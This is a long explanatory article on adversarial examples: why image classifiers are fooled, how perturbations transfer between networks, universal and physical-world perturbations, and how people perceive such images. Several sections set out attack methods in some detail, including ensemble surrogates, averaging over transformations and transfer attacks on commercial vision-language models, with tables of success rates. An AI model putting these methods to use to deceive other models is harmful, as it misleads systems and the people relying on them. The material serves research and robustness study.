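Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain, among other things, why perturbations look like noise, why they transfer between models, and why making a classifier more robust reduces its accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They think an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which in some networks may not be superposition.

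The narrower claim fits the evidence better. Karpathy's linear classifier was easy to fool even though it had far more inputs than classes and no hidden layer where extra features could overlap. AlexNet's last layer also has more dimensions than classes, so the directions for bus and ostrich don't have to overlap there, although thousands of other features may overlap in that layer and earlier ones. Overlap can explain many facts that were already known, but this is weaker support than it seems because the linear explanation and non-robust features can explain several of the same facts.

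Researchers do not yet know how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from superposition. To find out, they would have to reduce the overlap between features throughout a trained image classifier, without using perturbed images or changing its width, training data or clean accuracy, and then attack it as strongly as possible. Bereska and colleagues suggest, as one option, changing the network's design to discourage superposition. The experiment would also need a control network with equally small gradients but the original overlaps, because smaller gradients alone can make a network harder to fool.

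If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, removing it should raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from near zero to roughly the level that adversarial training reaches. If it is one of several sufficient causes, the same attacks should still succeed with perturbations nearly as small, by exploiting other weaknesses.

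## Whether the perturbation works on other networks, other photos and printed copies

Szegedy and colleagues computed each ostrich pattern for one photograph and one set of weights, so it could easily have been useless against any other network. To test how specific such patterns are, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images of handwritten digits in half, trained networks A and B on the first half, and trained network C on the second. A and C had the same design, while B had larger layers. For each network, they computed the smallest perturbations that made it misclassify every test digit, then showed the altered digits to the other two networks.

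| Test digits | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Perturbed for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Perturbed for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbed for A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Perturbed for B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Perturbed for C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
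| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Each network already got about 2% of the clean digits wrong. The perturbations for A raised C's error only to 5.9%. When the researchers lengthened each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction, C's error rose to 43%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, giving an error of 2.7%. The paper describes the lengthening as a 40% increase in size, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of two thirds. The smallest perturbation that fools A stops just past A's decision boundary. C's boundary seems to lie somewhat further along in a similar direction, so most of the original perturbations fell short of it.

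Sharing training images mattered more here than sharing a design. The amplified perturbations made for A fooled B, which had the same training images but a different design, on 98% of digits. They fooled C, which had A's design but different training images, on only 43%.

Transfer can also work much better in one direction than in the other. In a second test, perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers caused a linear classifier to misclassify 38.2% of training digits, up from 6.7%. Perturbations of nearly the same size made for the linear classifier gave the network an error rate of only 3.9%.

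### Attacking a network through a surrogate

Someone who can't read a network's weights can't calculate its gradient. They can instead train or download another network for the same task, compute the perturbation on that, and show the altered image to the hidden network. The network that supplies the gradient is called a surrogate. (Other attacks send the hidden network many images and learn from its answers, but a transfer attack doesn't need any answers.)

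The surrogate doesn't have to resemble the hidden network closely. Suppose the hidden network's decision boundary is flat near the photograph, and the perturbation has a cosine similarity of $s$ with the shortest path to that boundary. The perturbation then has to be $1/s$ times as long as that path to reach the boundary. With a similarity of 0.1, that is ten times as long, whereas random noise at AlexNet's input size would have to be about 388 times as long. This is why a transferred perturbation can work where noise fails, and why transfer experiments usually allow much larger changes than the ostrich pictures needed.

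### Getting the second network to say "ostrich"

An untargeted attack transfers if the second network gives any wrong label, but a targeted attack transfers only if it gives the label the attacker chose. In the invented example, a perturbation lowered the bus logit from 8 to 5 and raised the ostrich logit from 1 to 9. Suppose a second network gives the clean photo the same logits for bus and ostrich, and 6 for minibus, but the perturbation lowers bus by only 2.5, raises ostrich by only 4 and leaves minibus unchanged. Minibus now has the highest logit at 6, ahead of bus at 5.5 and ostrich at 5, so the perturbation transfers as an untargeted attack but not as a targeted one.

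Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 photographs. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 grey levels. These are some of the success rates for perturbations computed on a ResNet-50:

| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
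| One sign step | Any wrong label | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Repeated sign steps | Any wrong label | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| GRA | Any wrong label | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |
| SU | Chosen label | 100% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| CFM | Chosen label | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
| L2T | Chosen label | 100% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

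Repeated sign steps worked better than a single step on the surrogate but worse on every other network in the table, because the extra steps exploit details of the ResNet-50 that the others don't share. SU had the same problem in a targeted attack, producing the chosen label every time on the surrogate but almost never on ViT, a vision transformer.

Stronger methods prevent this kind of overfitting by varying the surrogate's inputs or internal computations during the attack. CFM, for instance, mixes internal features from other, clean images into those of the altered one. L2T transforms the image before each gradient calculation. It was designed for untargeted attacks but had the best targeted results of the image-transforming methods in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better.

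The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and most of the untargeted ones for 10, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the attack's goal. Still, SU always reached the chosen class on the surrogate, so that step is clearly not what makes targeted transfer difficult. This agrees with Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found that forcing a chosen label on a network the attacker can read takes only a slightly larger change than causing any error.

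### Using several surrogates at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017) that targeted perturbations computed on a single ImageNet network rarely made another network give the target label. To improve transfer, they computed one perturbation against several networks together, averaging the probabilities that the networks give the target. Later versions of the method average the logits or losses instead.

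A simple model shows why averaging gradients over several surrogate networks helps a perturbation fool another network. Suppose each network's gradient has a part of length 1 that all networks share and a private part of length 3 that is unrelated to the other networks' gradients. Any two gradients then have a cosine similarity of 0.10. Averaging the gradients of five surrogates keeps the shared part at 1 but shrinks the private part to 3/√5, or about 1.3. The similarity to a sixth network's gradient rises to 0.19, so the perturbation has to be only about 5 times as long as the shortest one that would fool that network, instead of 10 times. With unlimited surrogates, the factor would fall only to about 3.2, because the sixth network's gradient still has its own private part.

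In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, repeated sign steps with momentum, computed on the ResNet-50 alone, fooled ViT on 14.5% of photographs and Swin on 28.1%. Using four convolutional networks as surrogates raised these rates to 32.2% and 65.3%. All four rates are for untargeted attacks. ViT and Swin are transformers, a type of network that wasn't among the surrogates.

### Do shared non-robust features predict transfer?

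If the shared part of the gradient comes from patterns in the photographs, networks that pick up the same patterns should be vulnerable to the same perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with their relabelled CIFAR-10 images, which carry ResNet-50 perturbations that push each image toward a fixed wrong class. They trained five network designs on these images and measured how well each classified clean photographs. They also trained the same five designs on ordinary data and tried to fool them with perturbations from a ResNet-50.

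The network designs that learned more from the perturbed images were also easier to fool. VGG-16 learned the least and was the hardest to fool, which would make sense if it uses the patterns that a ResNet-50 relies on less. But five designs and one source network make a small sample, and general similarity to a ResNet-50 could both help a design learn from these images and make it easier to fool.

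Nakkiran's experiment supports the same conclusion, since his perturbations avoided shared patterns and almost never transferred. The two results make shared patterns a good explanation of transfer on CIFAR-10. They don't rule out an explanation based on how networks arrange features internally, which predicted transfer in the toy tasks of Stevinson and colleagues.

### One pattern for many photographs

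Karpathy's linear classifier uses the same goldfish weights for every picture, so adding a given faint goldfish pattern raises the goldfish score by the same amount in each one. A deep network's gradient changes between photographs, so a single pattern can work on many of them only if their gradients have something in common.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns as follows:

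1. Start with an empty pattern and a set of training photographs.
2. Add the pattern to one photograph. If the network's label doesn't change, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra change that alters the label, and add it to the pattern.
3. If the pattern now exceeds the budget, project it back.
4. Go on to the next photograph, and repeat the whole set until the pattern changes the label of most of them.

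These patterns, which change each pixel by at most 10 grey levels, changed the label of 78% to 94% of new photographs on six ImageNet networks. A pattern computed on VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks.

The researchers compared the shortest perturbations for many images and found that their directions clustered in relatively few dimensions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions changed about 38% of labels, compared with about 10% for an unrestricted random pattern. The decision boundaries near different photographs therefore have partly similar orientations.

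Universal patterns also transfer to newer networks. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn a written instruction into a perturbation without using the photograph as input. They tested the perturbations on four CLIP encoders that they hadn't used as surrogates. An encoder is the part of CLIP that converts an image into a list of numbers. The untargeted success rate on ImageNet was 64.7%, about the same as the 63.4% for X-Transfer, the strongest earlier method in their comparison. In image captioning, where a model describes an image, the rates on one standard set were only 19.3% and 21.0%.

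Universal patterns can also be targeted. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports patterns that steer a model's description towards a chosen picture. On GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, they succeeded on 85.5% of the photographs used to build them and on 61.7% of new ones. The patterns seem partly fitted to their training photographs, but most of their effect seems to carry over to new ones.

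### What a printer and a camera do to the pattern

The perturbation in a printed copy has to survive changes that a digital file avoids. The printer alters colours and blends neighbouring dots. The camera adds blur and noise, and lighting changes the brightness. Changing the camera's angle or distance shifts the picture onto different pixels. JPEG compression then describes each small block of the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less accurately.

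A fine pattern can lose most of its effect when it is shifted or blurred. In the linear example with 150,528 inputs, changing each pixel value by 1.8 grey levels shifted the score by 10.5, enough to overturn a lead of 5. If the weights look like static, sliding the whole pattern sideways by one pixel pairs each change with an unrelated weight. The effects then mostly cancel, and the score shifts by only about 0.03. If the pattern stays in place but blur replaces every value with the average of a 3 × 3 square, about a ninth of the effect remains, or 1.2. Neither copy would make the classifier call the bus an ostrich. Convolutional networks cope better with a sideways shift because they slide the same weights across the image.

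Some perturbations still work after being printed and photographed. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed a photograph of a washing machine with and without a perturbation and pointed a phone's camera at the prints. A classifier app on the phone labelled the clean print "washer" and a perturbed print "safe". The researchers had computed the perturbation without access to the app's network, so it had also transferred from one network to another.

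They also found that perturbations made in a single sign step survived printing and photographing better than those made in repeated steps. They suggest that repeated steps exploit subtler patterns, which are easier to destroy.

#### Averaging over the changes in advance

An attacker who expects such changes can include them in the optimisation. Instead of minimising the loss for one exact image, the attack minimises the average loss over many altered versions:

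$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L(T(x+r),\, t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is a randomly chosen change, such as a rotation, a different brightness or some blur, and $t$ is the target class. At each step, the attack averages the gradients for several randomly changed versions of the image. Parts of the perturbation that help at only one angle mostly cancel out, and the rest works across the whole range of changes.

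Coarse patterns survive small shifts and blur, but they need larger pixel changes to have the same effect. If the weights vary randomly from pixel to pixel and a block of 100 neighbouring pixels must all change by the same amount, most of their contributions cancel. The effect falls to about a tenth of what it would be if each pixel could change separately.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) designed the surface of a 3D-printed turtle to fool an ImageNet classifier on average across simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. In 100 real photographs taken from various viewpoints, the classifier called the turtle a rifle 82 times and a turtle only twice.

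### Commercial models that describe pictures

Commercial systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can describe a picture in words instead of choosing from a list of classes. In most such vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses these to write the answer. The companies don't publish the weights. Researchers therefore use public encoders such as CLIP as surrogates, and choose a target photograph instead of a target class. To get an answer about an ostrich, they would change the bus photograph until the surrogates give it nearly the same numbers as an ostrich photograph:

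$$\text{maximise } \sum_m \cos\big(f_m(x+r),\, f_m(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $f_m$ is the $m$-th surrogate encoder, $x_t$ is the target photograph and cos is the cosine similarity.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, added a term that also matches parts of the two pictures. They tested their attack on eleven commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of photographs for each model and changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels. They compared it with earlier attacks on the same pairs.

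| Model | New attack | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.4% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 67.3% |
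| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. The GPT-5.6 models resisted better than GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that a different attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

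#### What counts as a success

Jia and colleagues asked each model to describe the altered photograph and the target photograph in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. This test is looser than requiring a specific class label. If the target were an ostrich and the model described "a large bird in a dry field", GPT-4o might well score that as a match, whereas a classifier would have to answer "ostrich" and not "crane" or "bustard".

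Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used GPT-6.1 Sol as a judge. They also used a stricter measure, counting how many human-written keywords for each target picture appeared in the attacked model's description. They tested 100 pairs with a budget of 16 grey levels.

| Model and attack | Judged successful | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All keywords |
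|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 70% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra, weak older attack | 1% | 14% | 3% | 0% |

The attack in the last row barely works, yet it still matched a quarter of the keywords in 14% of cases, so some matches at this threshold are coincidence. The judge accepted only 1% of the same descriptions, so it doesn't approve everything. The new attack clearly gets some of the target's content into the answer, but on the two GPT models it conveyed every keyword in at most a fifth of cases. Adding two more encoders to the surrogates raised the judge's acceptance rate on GPT-6 Astra to 73% and the share of cases with all keywords to 29%.

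Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded about 60% of the time on both GPT models in their tests, but only 32.3% of the time on the older GPT-5.6 Sol when Jia and colleagues tried it with other photographs and another judge. The samples are also small, and with 100 pairs, chance alone can move a 60% rate by almost ten points in either direction. When Zhao and colleagues separately tested the attack's components, the full attack scored 68% on GPT-6 Astra instead of 60%.

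#### How visible the changes are

A budget of 16 grey levels allows much larger changes than those in the ostrich experiment. Zhao and colleagues report an ℓ2 size of 0.044 for their own attack and 0.036 to 0.047 for the strongest earlier ones. If these are root mean squares, as their size implies, 0.044 is about 11 grey levels, compared with 1.7 for the ostrich pictures. The original object stays recognizable, but the rates don't measure the effect of changes too faint to see. With a budget of 4 grey levels, every attack that Zhao and colleagues tested was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

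#### Compression, filtering and reasoning

Jia and colleagues also passed the altered pictures through common filters before testing them on six of the commercial models. The average success rate was 85.5% without a filter, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 60.5% after a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. These tests used 100 pairs that seem to be easier than average. The same attack averaged 75.0% on the full 1,000, and the earlier attacks also did about ten points better on the smaller set. The differences between filters are therefore more reliable than the success rates themselves.

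Part of this resilience comes from averaging over altered versions of the picture, as with printed copies. When Jia and colleagues stopped varying brightness and colour during the optimisation, unfiltered success fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Zhao and colleagues average over crops of the picture. Because a vision transformer divides its input into a fixed grid of patches, slightly shifting a crop changes the contents of every patch. The gradients from two largely overlapping crops can therefore be almost perpendicular, and averaging keeps what they share. Using several surrogates also helps. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), going back to a single surrogate reduced success by 40%.

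Letting a model reason before it answers seems to protect it little from these attacks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier attack, FOA-Attack, succeeded on 27.7% of pairs against the reasoning version of GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues measured 29.6% for the same attack on GPT-5.4 in their own setup. Zhao and colleagues observed that o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes noticed odd artefacts in a picture but still described the target. They argue that reasoning in words doesn't change the numbers the image encoder supplies.

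#### Why many perturbations still fail to transfer

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that vision-language models rely on different parts of the same picture. They marked the 20% of patches that each model treated as most important, then measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of patches in both by the number in either. For LLaVA, an open vision-language model, the overlap was 0.112 with one CLIP encoder and 0.109 with another. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.111, so the agreement was no better than chance. A map of the regions that best match a written description of the picture scored higher, at 0.223.

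Zhang and colleagues examined an existing attack that spread its changes almost without regard to those regions, with an overlap of 0.130. Their own attack concentrates on them, and they report that it transfers better. Importance maps are only a rough guide to which pixels can change an answer, so the low overlap doesn't prove that missing those regions is the main obstacle to transfer. It does fit the finding that the same altered photographs fooled some commercial models much more often than others.

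## Why the wrong label looks absurd to people

The 2013 pictures are striking because no person would mistake a school bus for an ostrich. The wrong label is so far from the right one partly because of choices people made about the target class, the training loss and the list of possible labels. It also reflects differences in what people and networks pick up from a picture, which psychologists and computer scientists have tested on human observers.

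### What networks answer when nobody picks the label

Szegedy and colleagues could also have chosen "minibus" as their target, since nearly every image lies close to every class in an ordinary network. The same photograph would then have shown a mistake that people sometimes make.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong labels appear when any mistake counts as a successful attack. They used 19,025 photographs that seven ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They computed perturbations on one network at a time, using projected gradient descent or the Carlini–Wagner attack, and collected 289,244 cases in which the altered picture fooled another network. In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was already among that network's five most probable classes for the clean photograph. Because the correct class takes one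 of those five places, a wrong label chosen at random would be among the other four only 0.4% of the time.

ImageNet's classes also belong to broader groups, such as birds or insects. The last column below shows how often a randomly drawn wrong label would be in the same group as the correct label.

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Same, if drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
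| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Cats | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

A perturbed dog is usually labeled as another breed of dog. Ozbulak and colleagues found that man-made objects, including buses, get labels from outside their group more often than living things do. But their wrong labels aren't arbitrary either. Living things ended up in the network's top five 72.8% of the time, compared with about 69% for everything else.

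These figures cover only pictures that fooled a second network, and projected gradient descent was allowed large changes, up to 38 grey levels. They don't measure how often an attack on the network that supplies the gradient produces a label closely related to the correct one. Still, they make it likely that much of the strangeness of "ostrich" comes from the attacker's choice of target.

Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as a successful attack. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) addresses this by sorting the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 broad groups and preventing the attack from choosing a label in the same group as the original, so the wrong answers are odd by design.

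### The loss doesn't distinguish an ostrich from a minibus

For a photograph of a bus, the usual training loss $L$ depends only on the probability of "bus", regardless of how the other 999 classes share the rest. In the invented example, the loss would have been the same if minibus had received the 98.0% that went to ostrich.

The gradient shows how training treats each wrong class. For a wrong class $i$ with logit $z_i$ and probability $p_i$, it is

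$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i$$

Training therefore lowers a wrong class's logit in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that class, regardless of what the class means or how absurd the mistake would look to people. On the clean photo, the model gave minibus 11.9% and ostrich 0.08%, so training pushes the minibus logit down about 150 times as hard as the ostrich logit.

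An ordinary network confuses buses with minibuses more often than with ostriches because photographs of buses and minibuses look more alike, but a targeted perturbation makes it choose "ostrich" anyway. A loss function that penalized "ostrich" more heavily than "minibus" would still count only mistakes on the training images, where the network already gives a bus almost no probability of being an ostrich.

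### A fixed list of answers

AlexNet has to divide its probability among 1,000 labels, and none of them means "a bus with an odd texture" or "none of these". Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, think this partly explains why the wrong label looks so strange. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier has a single output for both judgments, so if a perturbation makes "ostrich" the highest logit by a small margin, the bus gets the same label as a real ostrich.

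The argument about the fixed list of labels works best for pictures that show no object. It can't explain why the network stopped giving the right answer for the bus, because "school bus" is on the list and the bus is still clearly visible.

#### People guess the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar restriction. In eight experiments with 1,800 online participants, they showed people pictures that a machine had labelled in surprising ways. In seven of the experiments, they asked people to guess the machine's answer. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a classifier confidently labels as some object. For example, AlexNet labelled one round golden blob "bagel".

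They reported mainly how many participants did better than chance. With 48 pictures and all 48 labels on the screen, 88% did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure exaggerates the agreement. Someone choosing at random would match the machine on one picture in 48, so two matches were enough to count as agreeing, and half of the participants with exactly one match counted too. By this rule, about 45% of a blindfolded group would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead:

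| What people saw | What they chose between | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
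| Photographs with a small altered area | Machine's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-rendered 3D objects | Machine's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

When Zhou and Firestone showed a new group the abstract patterns and asked "What is this?", with the same 48 labels, average agreement with the machine was again about 10%. So the result doesn't depend on asking people to think like a machine. But 10% is fewer than five pictures out of 48, and none of the 335 participants in the two versions matched the machine on half of the pictures. On average, the machine's label was the ninth or tenth most popular choice.

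Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour and rough shape. For example, one pattern that the network classifies as "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve, and next to three random labels, "volcano" may be the only one that fits. The researchers therefore chose alternatives that also fit, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for this pattern. Across ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the other labels were random. Guessing would give 25%.

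The researchers made this test hard by choosing competing labels for things that resemble the picture. The network had those same competitors among its 1,000 classes, yet it gave its own label more than 99% confidence. People evidently find several labels plausible for patterns that the network assigns to only one.

People's agreement with the classifier also depends on which images they see. Dujmović and colleagues made new images that looked like static but that AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified confidently. When people saw three of these images and a target category, they picked the one the network had put in that category no more often than chance, and this was true of every image.

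Few of these pictures resemble the altered bus. In the photographs with a small altered area, people can see the perturbations, which sometimes look like miniature versions of the target object. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the panda picture, even when forced to choose. They suggest that the reason may be the limits of the eye or the screen, rather than the way people recognise objects.

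### A glimpse of less than a tenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to make faint perturbations transfer to people, as they can between networks. They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once. They placed a layer in front of every network that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the human eye does.

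Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. The perturbation could change a pixel value by 32 grey levels, enough for people to notice on the screen.

Any added pattern may make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down. The flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed two test networks' labels on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the upright version succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

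A second test offered only wrong answers. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer the perturbation targeted more than half the time in all three groups. Poor image quality alone can't explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment, with 38 participants and identical numbers in each group. They estimate that the upright perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped one.

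That is very different from calling a bus an ostrich. People usually chose between two similar animals or vegetables, saw the picture very briefly, and were shown a far larger change than in the ostrich experiment. In the aeroplane test, they had no button for "aeroplane". Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

There are two possible explanations for why people are harder to fool when they have more time to look at an image. Feedback connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages of the visual system, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks without such feedback.

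### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then dropped the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 grey levels. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

Each experiment used a different comparison:

- Two versions of a cat photograph, one perturbed to raise a network's probability of "cat" and one to lower it. The weakness is that people might simply prefer the sharper picture.
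- A photograph of something else, perturbed towards "cat", next to the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right. The patterns are equally strong, but one may still look more distorted.
- A photograph perturbed towards one class next to a version perturbed towards another, for instance "elephant" and "clock". Some blocks of trials asked for the more elephant-like picture and others for the more clock-like one.

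The last comparison addresses the weaknesses of the other two by asking both questions about the same pair of pictures. Someone who always preferred the sharper or the more distorted picture would choose the same one for both questions and score 50% overall. In all three comparisons, people leaned towards the network's answer, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first and 5 to 7 in the other two, averaged over all sizes of perturbation.

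Even a limit of 2 grey levels, close to the average change of 1.7 in the ostrich pictures, had a measurable effect. At that limit, in the comparison with two target classes, people chose in line with the perturbation 52% of the time. A network that the researchers hadn't used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If people and the network guessed whenever the perturbation had no effect, it decided 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

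The question was also an odd one, because participants asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat can see that neither is one. When people classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few mistakes, even with perturbations of 16 grey levels. The experiments therefore show that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that fool networks, but give no evidence that these patterns change what people think the object is.

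When participants compared perturbations from a convolutional network and a vision transformer, they more often said the transformer's looked like the target. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely. Participants tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

### Perturbations that do change what people report

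In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got much larger effects by computing the perturbations on robust networks. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a pattern afterwards, and chose which of nine animal categories described it best.

The largest perturbation in the main comparison had an ℓ2 length of 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. At this length, people named something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Both figures are corrected for random button presses. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

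Blending in part of a real photograph of the target, within the same length limit, had no such effect, and perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected people at all. Two changes of equal length in pixel space can therefore differ greatly in how much people notice them. People barely notice the ostrich perturbation, partly because its length is small and partly because it consists of patterns they hardly respond to.

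This experiment comes closer than the others to making a person see an ostrich. But an ℓ2 length of 30 means that pixel values typically change by about 20 grey levels, about 12 times the change in the 2013 pictures. People also had only nine labels to choose from. When the researchers started from arbitrary photographs from the internet, people chose the target label 55% of the time, but many of those photographs presumably showed things that none of the labels described.

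When a perturbation of this kind succeeds, it may have fooled people or simply changed what the picture shows, a distinction Elsayed and colleagues had discussed earlier. If people see a dog in the altered picture, it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes can efficiently alter what a picture shows, and that robust networks are a good guide to such changes. People still needed about twice as much perturbation as a robust network to make errors at the same rate.

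### Shapes in the averaged noise

Perturbations from ordinary networks may also contain recognisable shapes, hidden by detail that differs from network to network. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to uncover these shapes by averaging. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made ten copies with slight random noise, computed an untargeted perturbation for every copy on each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 results into one pattern.

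Averaging across networks keeps the part they share and shrinks the part specific to each, as in attacks that use several surrogates. If the specific part is three times as long as the shared part, averaging over 270 networks shrinks it to about 0.18 of the shared part's length, so a shape it had hidden can become visible.

In the averaged patterns, people could see the outline of a shark or a frog. Participants saw the patterns without the photographs and chose from 20 labels. For the repeated sign-step attack, they named the object in the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. This average excludes the best and the worst participant in each group. The researchers didn't test people on the unaveraged patterns. A VGG-16 network, which they had not used to compute the patterns, recognised 56.0% of the averaged ones but only 5.5% of those from a single network.

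The visible part of the perturbation also causes much of the loss in accuracy. With a change of about 5 grey levels per pixel value, the averaged pattern lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while the pattern from a single ResNet-50 lowered it to 63.3%. When the averaged pattern was restricted to the area inside the object's outline, it still lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. Restricted to the background, which covered a larger area, it left accuracy between 61% and 69%.

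However, these patterns contain the shape of the original object, with light and dark reversed. Adding such a pattern to the photograph lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. The pattern for an untargeted attack on a bus would probably show a faint negative of the bus and no bird.

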